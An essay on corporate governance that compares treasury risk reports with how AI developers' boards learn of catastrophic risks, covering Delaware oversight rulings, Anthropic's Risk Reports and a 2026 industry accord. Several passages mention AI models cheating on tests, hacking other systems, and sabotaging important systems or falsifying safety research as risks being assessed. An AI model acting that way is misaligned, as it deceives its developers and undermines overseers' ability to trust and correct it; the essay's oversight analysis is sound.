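# Standard risk reports for the boards of AI developers

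## What directors do and why they depend on reports

A standard risk report is a short document that a company's managers give its board of directors at fixed intervals and in the same form each time. Corporate treasurers, the managers who look after a company's cash, debt and foreign currency, write such reports about financial risk. A treasury report lists the size of each of the company's exposures, which are the positions or activities through which it could suffer or cause a loss. The report also shows the largest exposure the board allows in each case, called a limit, and the treasurer marks any limit the company has broken. A director who has never traded a currency can read the report in a few minutes and see where to ask questions.

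Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) carry some financial risks of this kind, along with quite different ones, such as the chance that one of their models will help somebody do serious harm. Their directors depend on reports for much the same reasons as directors anywhere.

### The board and the managers

In a US company, the shareholders elect the board, and the board appoints the chief executive. Many of these companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware law governs how their boards work. The Delaware Supreme Court restated the basic rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006), which is that the board either manages the company's business or directs the people who do. In practice, boards nearly always direct. Executives run the company from day to day, while the board meets from time to time to approve large decisions and judge how the executives are doing.

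A board must decide only a few things itself. Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, a ruling of Delaware's court for company disputes, named mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive. Officers and employees make most other decisions without the directors seeing them, and Allen pointed out that those ordinary decisions can still determine whether the company succeeds or fails.

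Some directors are also executives. Outside directors have no job at the company and usually have a career somewhere else. At AmSouth, the bank in *Stone v. Ritter*, seven of the eight directors then serving had never worked there. The bank had about 600 branches and more than 11,600 employees.

Outside directors are useful because they don't depend on the chief executive for a salary and can dismiss one who does the job badly. But they see far less of the company than its managers do. They rely on the papers managers send before meetings and the presentations managers give at them, so managers largely determine what directors know. Directors can ask for more information if they suspect it exists.

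Many outside directors of a technical company are also non-specialists. At an AI developer, this means they have business, legal or public experience but no training in building or testing AI models. They are not legally at fault for lacking that training. Allen quoted an earlier judge, Learned Hand: "Directors are not specialists like lawyers or doctors." They are general advisers, legally expected to make honest use of whatever ability they have.

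### What an AI developer does

An AI developer makes models and sells access to them. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings. Engineers set these with a computation called a training run, rather than by hand. The computation repeatedly adjusts the settings against a very large body of data until the model does better at whatever the engineers are measuring. A training run lasts weeks or months, uses thousands of specialised chips, and produces a new model or improves an old one. The engineers choose the data, the size of the model and the training method, but they cannot predict from those choices everything the finished model will be able to do.

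So they run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, for instance, testers might give it a few hundred programs with known flaws and count how many it breaks into. To find out how it behaves, they might set it a task that it cannot finish honestly and watch whether it cheats. The result depends partly on the testers, because a model that fails at something today may succeed next month with better instructions or more time.

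Deployment means putting a model to use. In an external deployment, customers reach the model through an app or connect their own software to it. In an internal deployment, the developer's staff and systems use it, perhaps to write code or run experiments on the next model. Internal use can begin well before any public release. The press will probably not notice it, and the directors won't know about it unless somebody tells them.

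All of this needs computing capacity, which a developer buys or leases through compute contracts. These often run for years and often require the developer to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The developer signs them based on a forecast of demand for models it may not have trained yet.

Allen's short list seems to fit these activities poorly. A very large compute contract may well come to the board for a vote, since a bad one could sink the company. A training run or a new internal use for a model could also lead to serious harm, but it looks much more like the ordinary business that managers settle among themselves.

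### The duty to have a reporting system

Most Delaware rulings on what directors owe the company when problems start out of their sight come from derivative suits, in which shareholders sue the directors on the company's behalf. The shareholders must first show, with specific allegations, that the board cannot fairly decide for itself whether to sue. At that stage, the judge takes the allegations as true.

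In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that a board with no cause for suspicion had no duty to run a "system of espionage" against its employees. Allen's ruling on Caremark, a health-care company with some 7,000 employees, narrowed that rule. Caremark paid doctors under consulting and research contracts, and some of those doctors referred patients to it. Federal law forbids paying for referrals of patients on the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid. The company eventually pleaded guilty and paid about $250 million.

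Allen thought the shareholders' claims against the directors were extremely weak, and he approved a settlement that gave the shareholders very little. But in the same opinion he set out the duty now named after the company. Directors must try in good faith to make sure that the company has an information and reporting system that they judge adequate to bring them the right information in time. He left the level of detail to their business judgment. He also conceded that even a rationally designed system will sometimes leave directors misinformed.

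Caremark's board, for example, depended on what auditors and lawyers told it. In February 1993 the company's outside auditor reported no material weakness in its controls, and lawyers had advised that the contracts with doctors were legal, but the first indictment came eighteen months later.

In *Stone v. Ritter* the Supreme Court adopted Allen's duty and held that directors breach it if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or if they have such a system and consciously fail to monitor it. Either way, the shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

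Two men used accounts at the bank AmSouth to defraud investors. At least one employee suspected something in 2000, but the bank did not file the warnings that federal law requires, and it paid $50 million in fines and penalties. The US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau found that the bank's anti-money-laundering programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight". The lower court accepted that information had not reached the board because the internal controls did not work.

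The directors won anyway because they had a compliance system: a department of nineteen people, a responsible officer who had briefed the board in each of the previous five years, and a board committee that reviewed the subject every quarter. Holland wrote that the shareholders were trying to equate "a bad outcome with bad faith".

### Blue Bell and Boeing

For years, claims of this kind nearly always failed. In two that survived, the boards had heard almost nothing about the most important danger, according to the shareholders' complaints and the company documents behind them. No trial had tested these accounts when the judges ruled.

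Blue Bell, a large ice cream maker, had trouble with listeria, a bacterium that can kill. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) compared what its managers knew, month by month, with the board's minutes. Inspectors had been finding faults in the plants since 2009, including condensation dripping into empty ice cream cartons. Five tests for listeria came back positive in 2013, and ten more in 2014. The managers had these results, but the board's minutes for 2014 contain no report of them.

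The directors did hear good news. In April 2014, when more tests came back positive, they learned of "a good report" from the Texas environmental regulator. In September they learned that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. The board did not discuss listeria when it met on 19 February 2015, though swabs the company took at its Texas plant that day tested positive. It first discussed listeria six days later, after a limited recall had begun in an outbreak that killed three people.

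The directors answered that the plants were subject to food-safety rules and regular government inspection, and that managers reported to them on operations. Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, was not persuaded. He reasoned that managers at any company will mention operations at every board meeting, so if that were enough, the duty would require nothing of directors. Food safety was "essential and mission critical" for a company that sold little but ice cream. The board had no committee for it, no set time in the year to discuss it, and no rule that managers must bring it the important reports. The court let the suit go ahead.

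The Boeing case is more relevant to standard reports because the company's directors received many of them. *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) concerned the 737 MAX, whose larger engines tended to push its nose up. Boeing corrected for this with software that relied on a single sensor and could force the nose down when the sensor failed. One aircraft crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

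According to the complaint, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, sent the board a monthly business summary with a dashboard on competitors. Once a year, a company-wide process collected the main risks for the directors to review. These papers dealt with production, finance and strategy. Employees' safety concerns went to an internal review board that did not report to the directors. The directors also did not see the internal analysis finding that a failure of the software could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react.

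After the first crash, the US aviation regulator estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years. Boeing reached the same conclusion in its own assessment. Muilenburg told the board that the aircraft was safe. The February 2019 dashboard left out the crash and recorded that Boeing's shares had closed at an all-time high.

Three days after the second crash, Muilenburg first added "safety metrics" to the monthly report, including lost workdays, recordable injuries and near misses. These measure workplace accidents, so directors could not have learned about a faulty sensor from them.

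Zurn described management's reports as "one-sided at best and false at worst", but placed the legal fault with the board, which had never required anything better. Regulatory approval of the aircraft did not make up for that failure. There was also evidence that directors knew what was missing. Shortly after the second crash, a director, Arthur Collins, proposed devoting a whole meeting to quality, partly to provide "necessary information for the Board". Zurn found that the shareholders had a case under both branches of the duty, for the missing system before the first crash and the ignored warning after it. The directors later agreed to settle for $237.5 million, according to the legal publisher JD Supra.

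### What the law does not check

These rulings require much less than good risk reports. Strine wrote that the court was examining only whether the board had tried to set up a reporting system, not whether the system had been effective. He listed several suits that had failed, including one against the directors of General Motors after customers had died. The board had a system for reporting risk, and the shareholders complained that it should have been better. Another concerned Citigroup, which lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages even though it had procedures to monitor risk.

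An AI developer could meet this standard fairly easily. A board committee on model safety that received a quarterly report would address most of what went wrong at Blue Bell. But if the report relied on weak evaluations, or measured the wrong thing as Boeing's first safety figures did, the directors would be badly misinformed even though they could still have done their legal duty in good faith.

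Under the second branch, a report that shows the company has broken a limit gives the directors a written warning, which they ignore at their own risk. The warning only helps if the reported figure is right and the limit is meaningful.

A treasury report is more demanding than anything in these cases because it compares a measured figure with a limit the board set in advance. It also relies on conditions that hold for money but may not hold for AI models. The question is whether the same kind of report on training runs, deployments and compute contracts can help non-specialist directors oversee a company that builds advanced AI.

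## How a corporate treasurer reports risk to a board

The board first approves a treasury policy that states which financial risks the company will accept, how large each may become and who may manage them. Directors should debate these limits then, before they read any report against them. The treasurer then lists the company's exposures, measures them, compares them with the limits, reduces some of them, and reports to the board what stayed within the policy and what did not.

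### The treasury policy

A treasury policy lets a board delegate financial decisions in a controlled way, as Boyce explains in *Policy matters*, an article for the Association of Corporate Treasurers (ACT), a British professional body. The board decides how much risk to accept, which kinds of financial contract the treasurer may use, and whether to approve major borrowing. The treasurer recommends limits to the board, writes the detailed procedures and manages the exposures from day to day. The policy should also make clear when the treasurer must refer a decision back to the board.

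Many organisations split their treasury policy into two or three documents, according to ACT's *The Group Treasurer*, a guide for people new to the job. The board usually approves a short summary each year rather than every detail. A longer document describes each risk and how the treasurer will manage it, and appendices list the company's banks and how much each employee may commit.

Agreeing on the limits is the hard part. *How to Write a Robust Treasury Policy and Limit Unwanted Outcomes* (Rebel, 2024) advises treasurers to show directors what would happen to the company in a base, best and worst case if it did nothing to protect itself. The directors can then decide how much variation the company can absorb. The outer limit is a loss that would push it towards bankruptcy. In practice the limit is usually tighter and depends on the company's loan conditions and how comfortable the executives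 are with leaving a risk unhedged.

Rebel, a consultant who used to work in treasury, concedes that there is no standard method for any of this. Clients' policies are often out of date, and some are copied from another organisation and still have its name in them. When Rebel asks why a limit isn't somewhat higher or lower, some treasurers can only answer that it is "industry standard", so even in treasury, a director who asks may not get a good answer.

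### From exposures to exceptions

Most exposures begin outside the treasury department. For example, when a salesperson agrees a price in euros, the company will lose money if the euro falls before the customer pays. The treasurer learns of this exposure from sales forecasts and finance staff in the subsidiaries, and finds others in loan agreements and bank statements.

After measuring an exposure, the treasurer may hedge it, which means signing a contract that should gain about as much as the exposure loses. In a forward contract, for instance, a bank agrees today to exchange the company's euros for dollars in six months at a fixed rate. This protects the company if the euro falls, but the company gives up any gain if it rises.

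*Financial risk management*, part of the 2025 accounts of the Finnish engineering company Valmet, reports a net exposure to the US dollar of about EUR 466 million from business contracts and loans. Opposing hedges worth EUR 477 million reduced that to EUR 12 million, after rounding. Valmet's board-approved policy caps the currency exposure that the treasurer may leave open, based on how much the company could lose. Between 10% and 60% of the company's debt must also carry a fixed interest rate, and at the end of the year 50% did.

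Treasury reports become less frequent and shorter as they move up the company. At Otago Polytechnic, a public college in New Zealand, the finance team sends the chief financial officer a cash report every day and a treasury report every month, and it reports exceptions whenever they occur. Under Rebel's sample policy, the chief financial officer and a risk committee see the company's exposure to each bank every month, while the board receives a single set of indicators every quarter.

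Directors seem to want short treasury reports. In HSBC's *10 ways to enhance the treasury and board relationship*, Jann Skinner, an outside director, recommends board papers of five pages. She wants to know whether the company has breached or is close to breaching any limit, and what managers plan to do about it. Treasury Today's *Treasury reporting* (2014) recommends using plain words instead of calculations wherever possible and including a commentary from management.

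### A one-page example

This example uses invented figures for an invented manufacturer that keeps its accounts in dollars and sells some of its products in Europe.

| Exposure | Measure | Limit | Headroom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest liquidity in the forecast | $310m | At least $250m | $60m | Within limit |
| Net debt divided by EBITDA | 2.8 | At most 3.5 | EBITDA can fall by $50m | Within limit |
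| Loss if the euro falls 10% (expected sales of EUR 200m, 60% hedged) | $8.8m | None shown | – | – |
| Largest deposit with one bank | $115m | At most $100m | –$15m | Breach, corrected in two days |

Liquidity is a company's cash plus whatever it can borrow immediately under agreements it has already signed. Liquidity risk is the risk that this won't cover the company's bills when they fall due. The treasurer reports the lowest point in the liquidity forecast because today's balance could be misleading. A company may have plenty of cash in December and run short in March, when it has paid for materials but not yet collected from its customers.

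A non-specialist director can tell that the manufacturer expects to stay $60m above the board's minimum, and can ask what might cost it $60m. In the Barclays guide *Informing the board about treasury policy*, Macdonald suggests that directors also ask what would have to happen for the company to be in financial trouble. The treasurer should know how much the forecast allows for unexpected events.

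The next line covers covenant risk, the risk of breaking a condition that lenders write into a loan agreement. This covenant compares the company's net debt (its borrowings minus its cash) with its EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), a rough measure of what the business earns. Depreciation and amortisation are the yearly deductions accountants make for the cost of equipment and other long-lived assets.

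The manufacturer has net debt of $700m and EBITDA of $250m, a ratio of 2.8, and its lenders allow a ratio of up to 3.5. If net debt stays the same, EBITDA can fall by $50m, or 20%, to $200m before the company breaches the covenant. A director who doesn't understand loan agreements can still ask whether earnings fell by more than 20% in the last recession. According to adidas' *Annual Report 2025*, if the company broke a covenant on its credit lines and could not obtain a waiver, it would have to repay the borrowings immediately.

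Directors also need to know whether the limit has changed. In a note to its accounts headed *Long-term Debt and Short-term Borrowings*, one US manufacturer reported a ratio of 4.13 at the end of 2025, against a covenant limit of 4.50. The company would have breached the previous limit for that quarter, which was 4.00 until the lenders agreed to raise it in July. They required an early repayment of $35 million and restricted dividends and share buybacks.

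The euro line shows currency risk, the risk that exchange rates move against the company. The manufacturer expects EUR 200m of sales and has hedged 60% of them, which leaves EUR 80m unhedged. At $1.10 to the euro, those sales are worth $88m. If the euro falls 10% to $0.99, they are worth $79.2m, a loss of $8.8m. EBITDA can fall by $50m before the company breaches the covenant, so a director can see that this loss alone would not cause a breach. Because the line shows no limit, the director can also ask whether the policy requires a 60% hedge or the treasurer chose that figure.

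The last line concerns counterparty risk, the risk that the other side of a contract fails to pay. A bank is a counterparty because a deposit is in effect a loan to the bank. The manufacturer had $115m in one bank when the board allows $100m. The treasurer moved the excess within two days, and no money was lost. The line shows that somebody checked the balance against the limit and acted. A director might still ask how the money built up and whether this has happened before. Macdonald recommends applying limits to whole banking groups as well as to single banks, so a director might also ask whether the $115m includes deposits with the bank's sister companies.

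Since every amount is in dollars, directors can combine the lines. If the bank failed when liquidity was at its lowest, and the manufacturer could not withdraw its $115m, liquidity would drop to $195m, well below the minimum. Even with a deposit exactly at the $100m limit, liquidity would drop to $210m, so the company could comply with the board's deposit limit and still breach its liquidity minimum. If the euro also fell 10%, and the full $8.8m came off both cash and earnings, the covenant ratio would rise to about 3.4, which is only just inside the covenant.

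### The seven assumptions

An AI developer could copy the layout of this page in an afternoon. It would be much harder to copy the conditions that allow directors to rely on it. There are seven:

1. The list of exposures is complete.
2. The exposures share a unit.
3. The measure tracks the risk.
4. The past is a fair guide to the next period.
5. There is time to act, and the company can survive the loss.
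6. Those who report do not set their own limits or check their own figures.
7. What the report measures does not adapt to the measuring.

If the manufacturer had another $200m loan that the treasurer had left out, its true ratio would be 3.6, and it would already have breached its covenant. In treasury work, the main safeguard against such omissions is confirmation by outsiders. Auditors ask a company's banks to confirm its accounts and loans, and banks confirm each currency trade separately. But an auditor can only ask the banks and lenders it knows about. One treasurer quoted by ACT would have liked simply a clear list of all the bank accounts on joining a mid-sized multinational. Rebel finds that treasurers usually know there is a delay between when the business creates an exposure and when they hedge it, but can't reasonably quantify it.

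First Brands, a US supplier of car parts, went bankrupt in 2025 with more than $6 billion in known loans. Its restructuring advisers then found over $3 billion in further liabilities, according to SFNet's *Lender Clash Over First Brands Collateral Spotlights Off-Balance Sheet Risks* (2025). Much of this came from factoring, in which a company sells its customers' unpaid invoices to a finance firm for immediate cash. Prosecutors have charged the founder, Patrick James, and his brother Edward over alleged fake invoices and concealed debts. Both have pleaded not guilty, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2026).

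Market prices let a treasurer express exposures to euros, nickel and interest rates in a common unit, dollars, and anybody can look those prices up. Valmet values its currency contracts from market data, and only some of its shareholdings lack an observable price. But the same amount of cash can be less useful in one country than in another. Of the EUR 1,617 million in cash that adidas reported at the end of 2025, EUR 287 million was held by subsidiaries in places such as Russia, where exchange controls or other laws meant the rest of the group could not always use it. Some serious risks have no price at all. ACT found that many organisations withdrew requests for government support during the pandemic because they were more worried about their reputations, a concern that no line in the manufacturer's report would have shown.

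How well a measure tracks risk depends heavily on its definition. The liquidity line is fairly reliable, since a company that runs out of cash cannot pay its bills. EBITDA is less reliable. Accounting standards and auditors constrain the profit figure it starts from, but borrowers and lenders negotiate what may be added back. These add-backs can include savings that the company has not made yet. *EBITDA Addbacks*, an academic paper on these definitions, cites a study by the rating agency S&P Global of company acquisitions in which borrowers' projections of adjusted EBITDA exceeded the actual figure by about 30% on average over the next two years. Koeppel (2026), in *EBITDA Addbacks in M&A*, reports that only 8% of companies in S&P's latest survey beat management's projection in the first year.

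People selling a company have unusual reasons to be optimistic, so an ordinary manufacturer's figures should be more accurate than theirs. Still, if the manufacturer's EBITDA of $250m were a projection that proved 30% too high, actual EBITDA would be about $192m and the ratio would be 3.6, above the covenant limit.

The manufacturer's four measures rely on the past to different degrees. The bank can confirm the size of a deposit today. The lowest liquidity is a forecast, and ACT describes many companies' cash forecasts as consistently inaccurate. Treasurers can check theirs each month against what happened, which is probably their best protection. The 10% fall in the euro is an assumption about what might reasonably happen, and treasurers can compare it with decades of exchange rates.

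Many companies go further and calculate value at risk, a loss they should exceed only rarely if markets keep behaving as they have. A value at risk of £100m at 95% over a year means the company expects to lose more than £100m in only one year out of twenty. The calculation can go out of date overnight. A standard measure of how much the pound was expected to move against the dollar rose from 10% the day before Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union to 16% the next day. As ACT points out, value at risk also predicted only a fraction of the 2008 crash.

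Directors can accept some errors in the forecast if there is time to correct them. The manufacturer fixed its breach in two days because money moves between banks quickly. Companies also pay for credit lines before they need them, to give themselves more time. Valmet signed a five-year line of EUR 450 million in 2025 and had not drawn on it by the end of the year. Other exposures are slower to reduce, and Rebel notes that selling a factory takes far longer than selling bonds.

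A company can also run out of time while it is still reporting. Carillion, a British construction company with 43,000 employees, came to depend on short-term bank loans, could not easily replace them as its business struggled, and went into liquidation in 2018. ACT argues that accurate cash forecasts and stress tests would have given its board time to consider alternatives such as cutting the dividend. That may be right, though a forecast would not have made the banks more willing to lend.

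Larger treasuries divide the work so that people don't check their own. One group makes the trades, another confirms them with the bank, and a third makes the payments and records them. Rebel's sample policy bars anyone who values or reports on trades from making, confirming or settling them. This separation is hard to arrange in a small department, and ACT puts the average treasury team at a multinational at only four people, or two excluding companies with hundreds of treasury staff. Outside auditors examine the accounts, and the board approves the limits, but the treasurer recommends those limits in the first place. The policies at Allied Lyons, a British food and drink group, gave its treasury team enough room to speculate on the dollar for profit, and the company announced losses of £150 million in 1991.

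Orange County, California, is perhaps the most worrying example for non-specialist directors. Its treasurer, Robert Citron, averaged returns of 9.03% in the 1980s and won awards. His reports left out what would happen if interest rates rose, and the county's elected supervisors did not know enough to challenge them. Rates rose, and the county went bankrupt. An auditor might not have helped if the people being audited could have chosen a compliant one. First Brands picked its outside auditor so that it could "do what we want", according to the court-appointed examiner's report described in Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Report Details First Brands Accounting, Audits* (2026).

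The last assumption is easy to overlook in treasury work because it usually holds for market prices. The euro does not fall faster because a manufacturer starts measuring its euro exposure. But people do respond to measurement. ACT describes colleagues who always forecast too much revenue, others who forecast too little, and some who overstate their costs to keep a reserve for themselves. The treasurer then has to guess how far to correct each person's forecast. ACT suggests asking every department how good and how bad its result could be, instead of for a single number.

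First Brands employees received bonuses for accounting adjustments that inflated profit margins, according to the examiner. GTR's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes "critical" to First Brands alleged fraud* reports that the company also obtained money from lenders by sending them spreadsheets of falsified invoice data. James denies committing fraud. The North American lenders typically did not see the invoices themselves. In Europe, banks often drew the data directly from a company's systems, which executives told the examiner would have exposed discrepancies quickly. The European teams at Citi and BBVA turned First Brands down after finding problems in the information it gave them.

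## What the boards of AI developers are told now

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published rules on how information about its most serious risks reaches its directors. The rules are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy does not cover financial risk, so any information the directors get about compute contracts must come from elsewhere.

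### How a Risk Report reaches Anthropic's directors

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all the models the company has released, along with any internal model that Anthropic thinks could sabotage its work or automate research in ways significantly riskier than earlier models could. For each model, Anthropic describes what the model can do, how it behaves in tests, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. The company must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, so the report is partly a defence of its own decisions.

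Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write the first draft. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks outside experts for comments too. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two approve the report and decide what it means for training and deployment.

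After that, they must promptly send the report to the board, with their decisions and the internal comments. The same papers go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic set up in 2023 to hold the company to its public purpose. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees have no financial stake in the company but hold a special class of shares that gives them a power to elect directors, which grows in stages until they can elect a majority of the board.

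So directors normally receive the report after the executives have made their decision. They also get the internal comments, which may be more useful to a non-specialist than the report itself. A director who can't judge a test of cyberattack skills can still read a colleague's objection to it and ask how the authors answered it.

Anthropic's board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report themselves only when comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. For example, Anthropic might conclude that a new model could give real help to a bioterrorist, but argue that releasing it would add little danger because a rival already sold an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Executives who want to release the model have a reason to find this argument convincing. Directors with business experience are fairly well placed to question it, because it depends on what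 competitors are doing as well as on the technology.

Writing for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund suggest in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic could go further and require the board's approval before it deploys any model above a certain level of capability. They think this would be a relatively small burden. They welcome the Risk Reports, and knew of no other leading developer that gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. But they point out that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

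The board may not learn of an internal model from a Risk Report until about seven months after staff start using it. Each report describes the company as it stood on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may not come out for another six months. A model that staff start using the day after the first cut-off might therefore not appear until the second report. Anthropic has a separate rule that limits this delay. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly. However, it could make that determination some time after staff begin using the model.

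The board also receives a quarterly update on possible breaches of the policy. Staff can report these anonymously, and the update must include reports that Anthropic investigated and could not substantiate. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly. The quarterly update is the closest thing in the policy to a treasurer's list of breaches, but it depends on employees noticing and reporting problems, while a treasurer checks every bank balance against its limit.

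The board approves the rules themselves, as it would a treasury policy, and the rules change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its rules between February and July 2026. The April and July versions adjusted the definition of its capability threshold for automated research, meaning the level of dangerous ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The board does not approve the tests. In October 2024, Anthropic decided against having the board approve them in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often. Treasurers rarely have this problem because a bank balance means the same thing from one quarter to the next.

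### The August 2026 Risk Report as a board paper

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). At two minutes a page, it would take more than six hours to read. By comparison, the outside director Jann Skinner recommends that treasury papers be five pages long. The report opens with an executive summary, and the directors may well have received other briefings, but the policy doesn't require a short version for the board.

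The report would have told directors that Anthropic's staff were using an unreleased model, which the company calls Model 2. Outsiders could not see this. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, quotes Anthropic's description of the model as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", which was then the company's top model.

The report's best-known rating concerns misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic assessed the risk of a severe form, in which a model with access to important systems sabotages them, perhaps by falsifying safety research, and makes a later catastrophe more likely. It rated this risk "very low" in February and raised the rating to "low" in August.

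Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents to explain the change in rating, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In Mowshowitz's account, the company's arguments still pointed to a very low risk, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Both could be true, since an unexpected incident can make people doubt their earlier estimates. But a director who saw only the new rating could not tell whether the danger had grown, which might call for tighter safeguards, or Anthropic had become less sure of how large it was, which might call for better tests.

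A treasurer would recognize Anthropic's method, which breaks the risk down into the chance of misalignment, the harm that would follow, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. In an invented example, there is a 1% chance of a misalignment that could do $1 trillion of damage, and safeguards would fail to prevent a tenth of it. The expected loss would be 0.01 × $1 trillion × 0.1, or $1 billion, which a board could compare with a limit.

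The Risk Report states its conclusions about these terms in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". Mowshowitz accepts the arithmetic but doubts that anybody can measure the terms. His doubt seems right for now, and made-up numbers would probably mislead directors more than words like these do. But without numbers, directors can't work out the headroom, which is the distance between the present measure and its limit.

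They also have no agreed limit for the rating. Earlier versions of the policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks at an acceptable level. As Williams and Freund explain, the company dropped this implied commitment in February 2026 because it thought less careful developers would take the lead if it paused alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Otherwise, a change from "low" to "high" would not automatically stop anything, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide what to do.

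The other ratings also need explanation. Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its best tests had saturated, meaning that models now score too well on them for the results to show how much further their abilities go. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk.

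The ratings also may not lead directors to the most important page. The Next Web argued in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the most serious disclosure was in the fourth section, where Anthropic revealed an eleven-month gap in its biological-weapon filters. A treasurer would report a lapse like that as a breach on the first page.

### Boards at other developers

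Other developers have published much less about what their directors see. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared what 12 developers had promised in their frameworks, which are published policies, like Anthropic's, on catastrophic risk. The researchers work at SaferAI, which studies how developers manage risk.

They drew up 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked all the results. The team then calculated weighted averages for four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process.

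Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, had the lowest, 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers deliberately set a demanding standard, so a low score doesn't show that a company is careless. They judged only what companies promised in their frameworks, and a company might do more in private or break its promises. The researchers scored Anthropic on its May 2025 policy, which predates its Risk Reports. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates that came third.

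The researchers credited only three developers with oversight by a board-level risk committee: OpenAI, Anthropic and the South Korean internet company Naver. They included Anthropic although it had no designated risk committee, and gave it 25% on this criterion because its board approved the policy and received reports. The other nine developers scored 10% or less.

| Developer | Overall | Risk governance | Board risk committee | Risk reports to executives and board |
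|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 90% | 75% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 10% or less | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 90% | 10% |

Naver's two scores on the right show why a committee is not enough. Its framework gives final decisions to the board or its risk management committee, but contains almost nothing about the reports that would inform those decisions. Directors could make the final decision about a model with no assurance of learning much about it first.

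At OpenAI, the information goes through more stages. Staff write one report on what a model can do and another on the safeguards they plan. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who can also decide without the group. According to the framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from the leaders, and the board can reverse a decision if necessary.

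On paper, this gives OpenAI's directors more power to intervene than Anthropic's policy ordinarily gives its board. But Anthropic must send its directors every Risk Report, while OpenAI's committee has "visibility into processes" and can ask for what it needs. The right to ask is most useful when directors already know what is missing. A Boeing director proposed a meeting on quality to get the board the information it needed, but only after the second crash.

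Google's published arrangements are vaguer. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, scored 20% overall and 12% for risk governance. Its framework leaves reviews of updates to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether these bodies advise or oversee. Google DeepMind is also one part of Alphabet, a much larger company whose directors also oversee search, advertising and cloud computing. The framework does not show whether those directors receive good papers on AI risk.

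Amazon has an escalation rule that looks more like treasury practice, because it is fixed in advance and has named recipients. If a model exceeds one of Amazon's capability thresholds, the testing team must report this to the senior vice-president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. The rule doesn't require the team to tell the board, though, and one of the three recipients is the executive whose team built the model.

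In the assessment, all 12 developers also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they are willing to accept. They tended to use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A board that wanted a column of limits in its standard report would have to agree on most of them from scratch.

### The White House Accord

Six companies have since promised to give their boards a larger role. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding".

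The companies agreed to four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, including whether they hack into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure the controls work and any problems are fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

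The fourth layer is the most relevant to directors. According to the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the committee is to "oversee and receive reports" from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It must also make sure the company fixes any problems they find. This would be a change for Anthropic, whose July 2026 policy gives the board a role but doesn't mention a committee.

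The Accord would also address one of the faults the Delaware court found at Blue Bell, where no board committee was responsible for food safety. Because the auditors report to the committee, its members should hear from someone other than the managers who run the controls.

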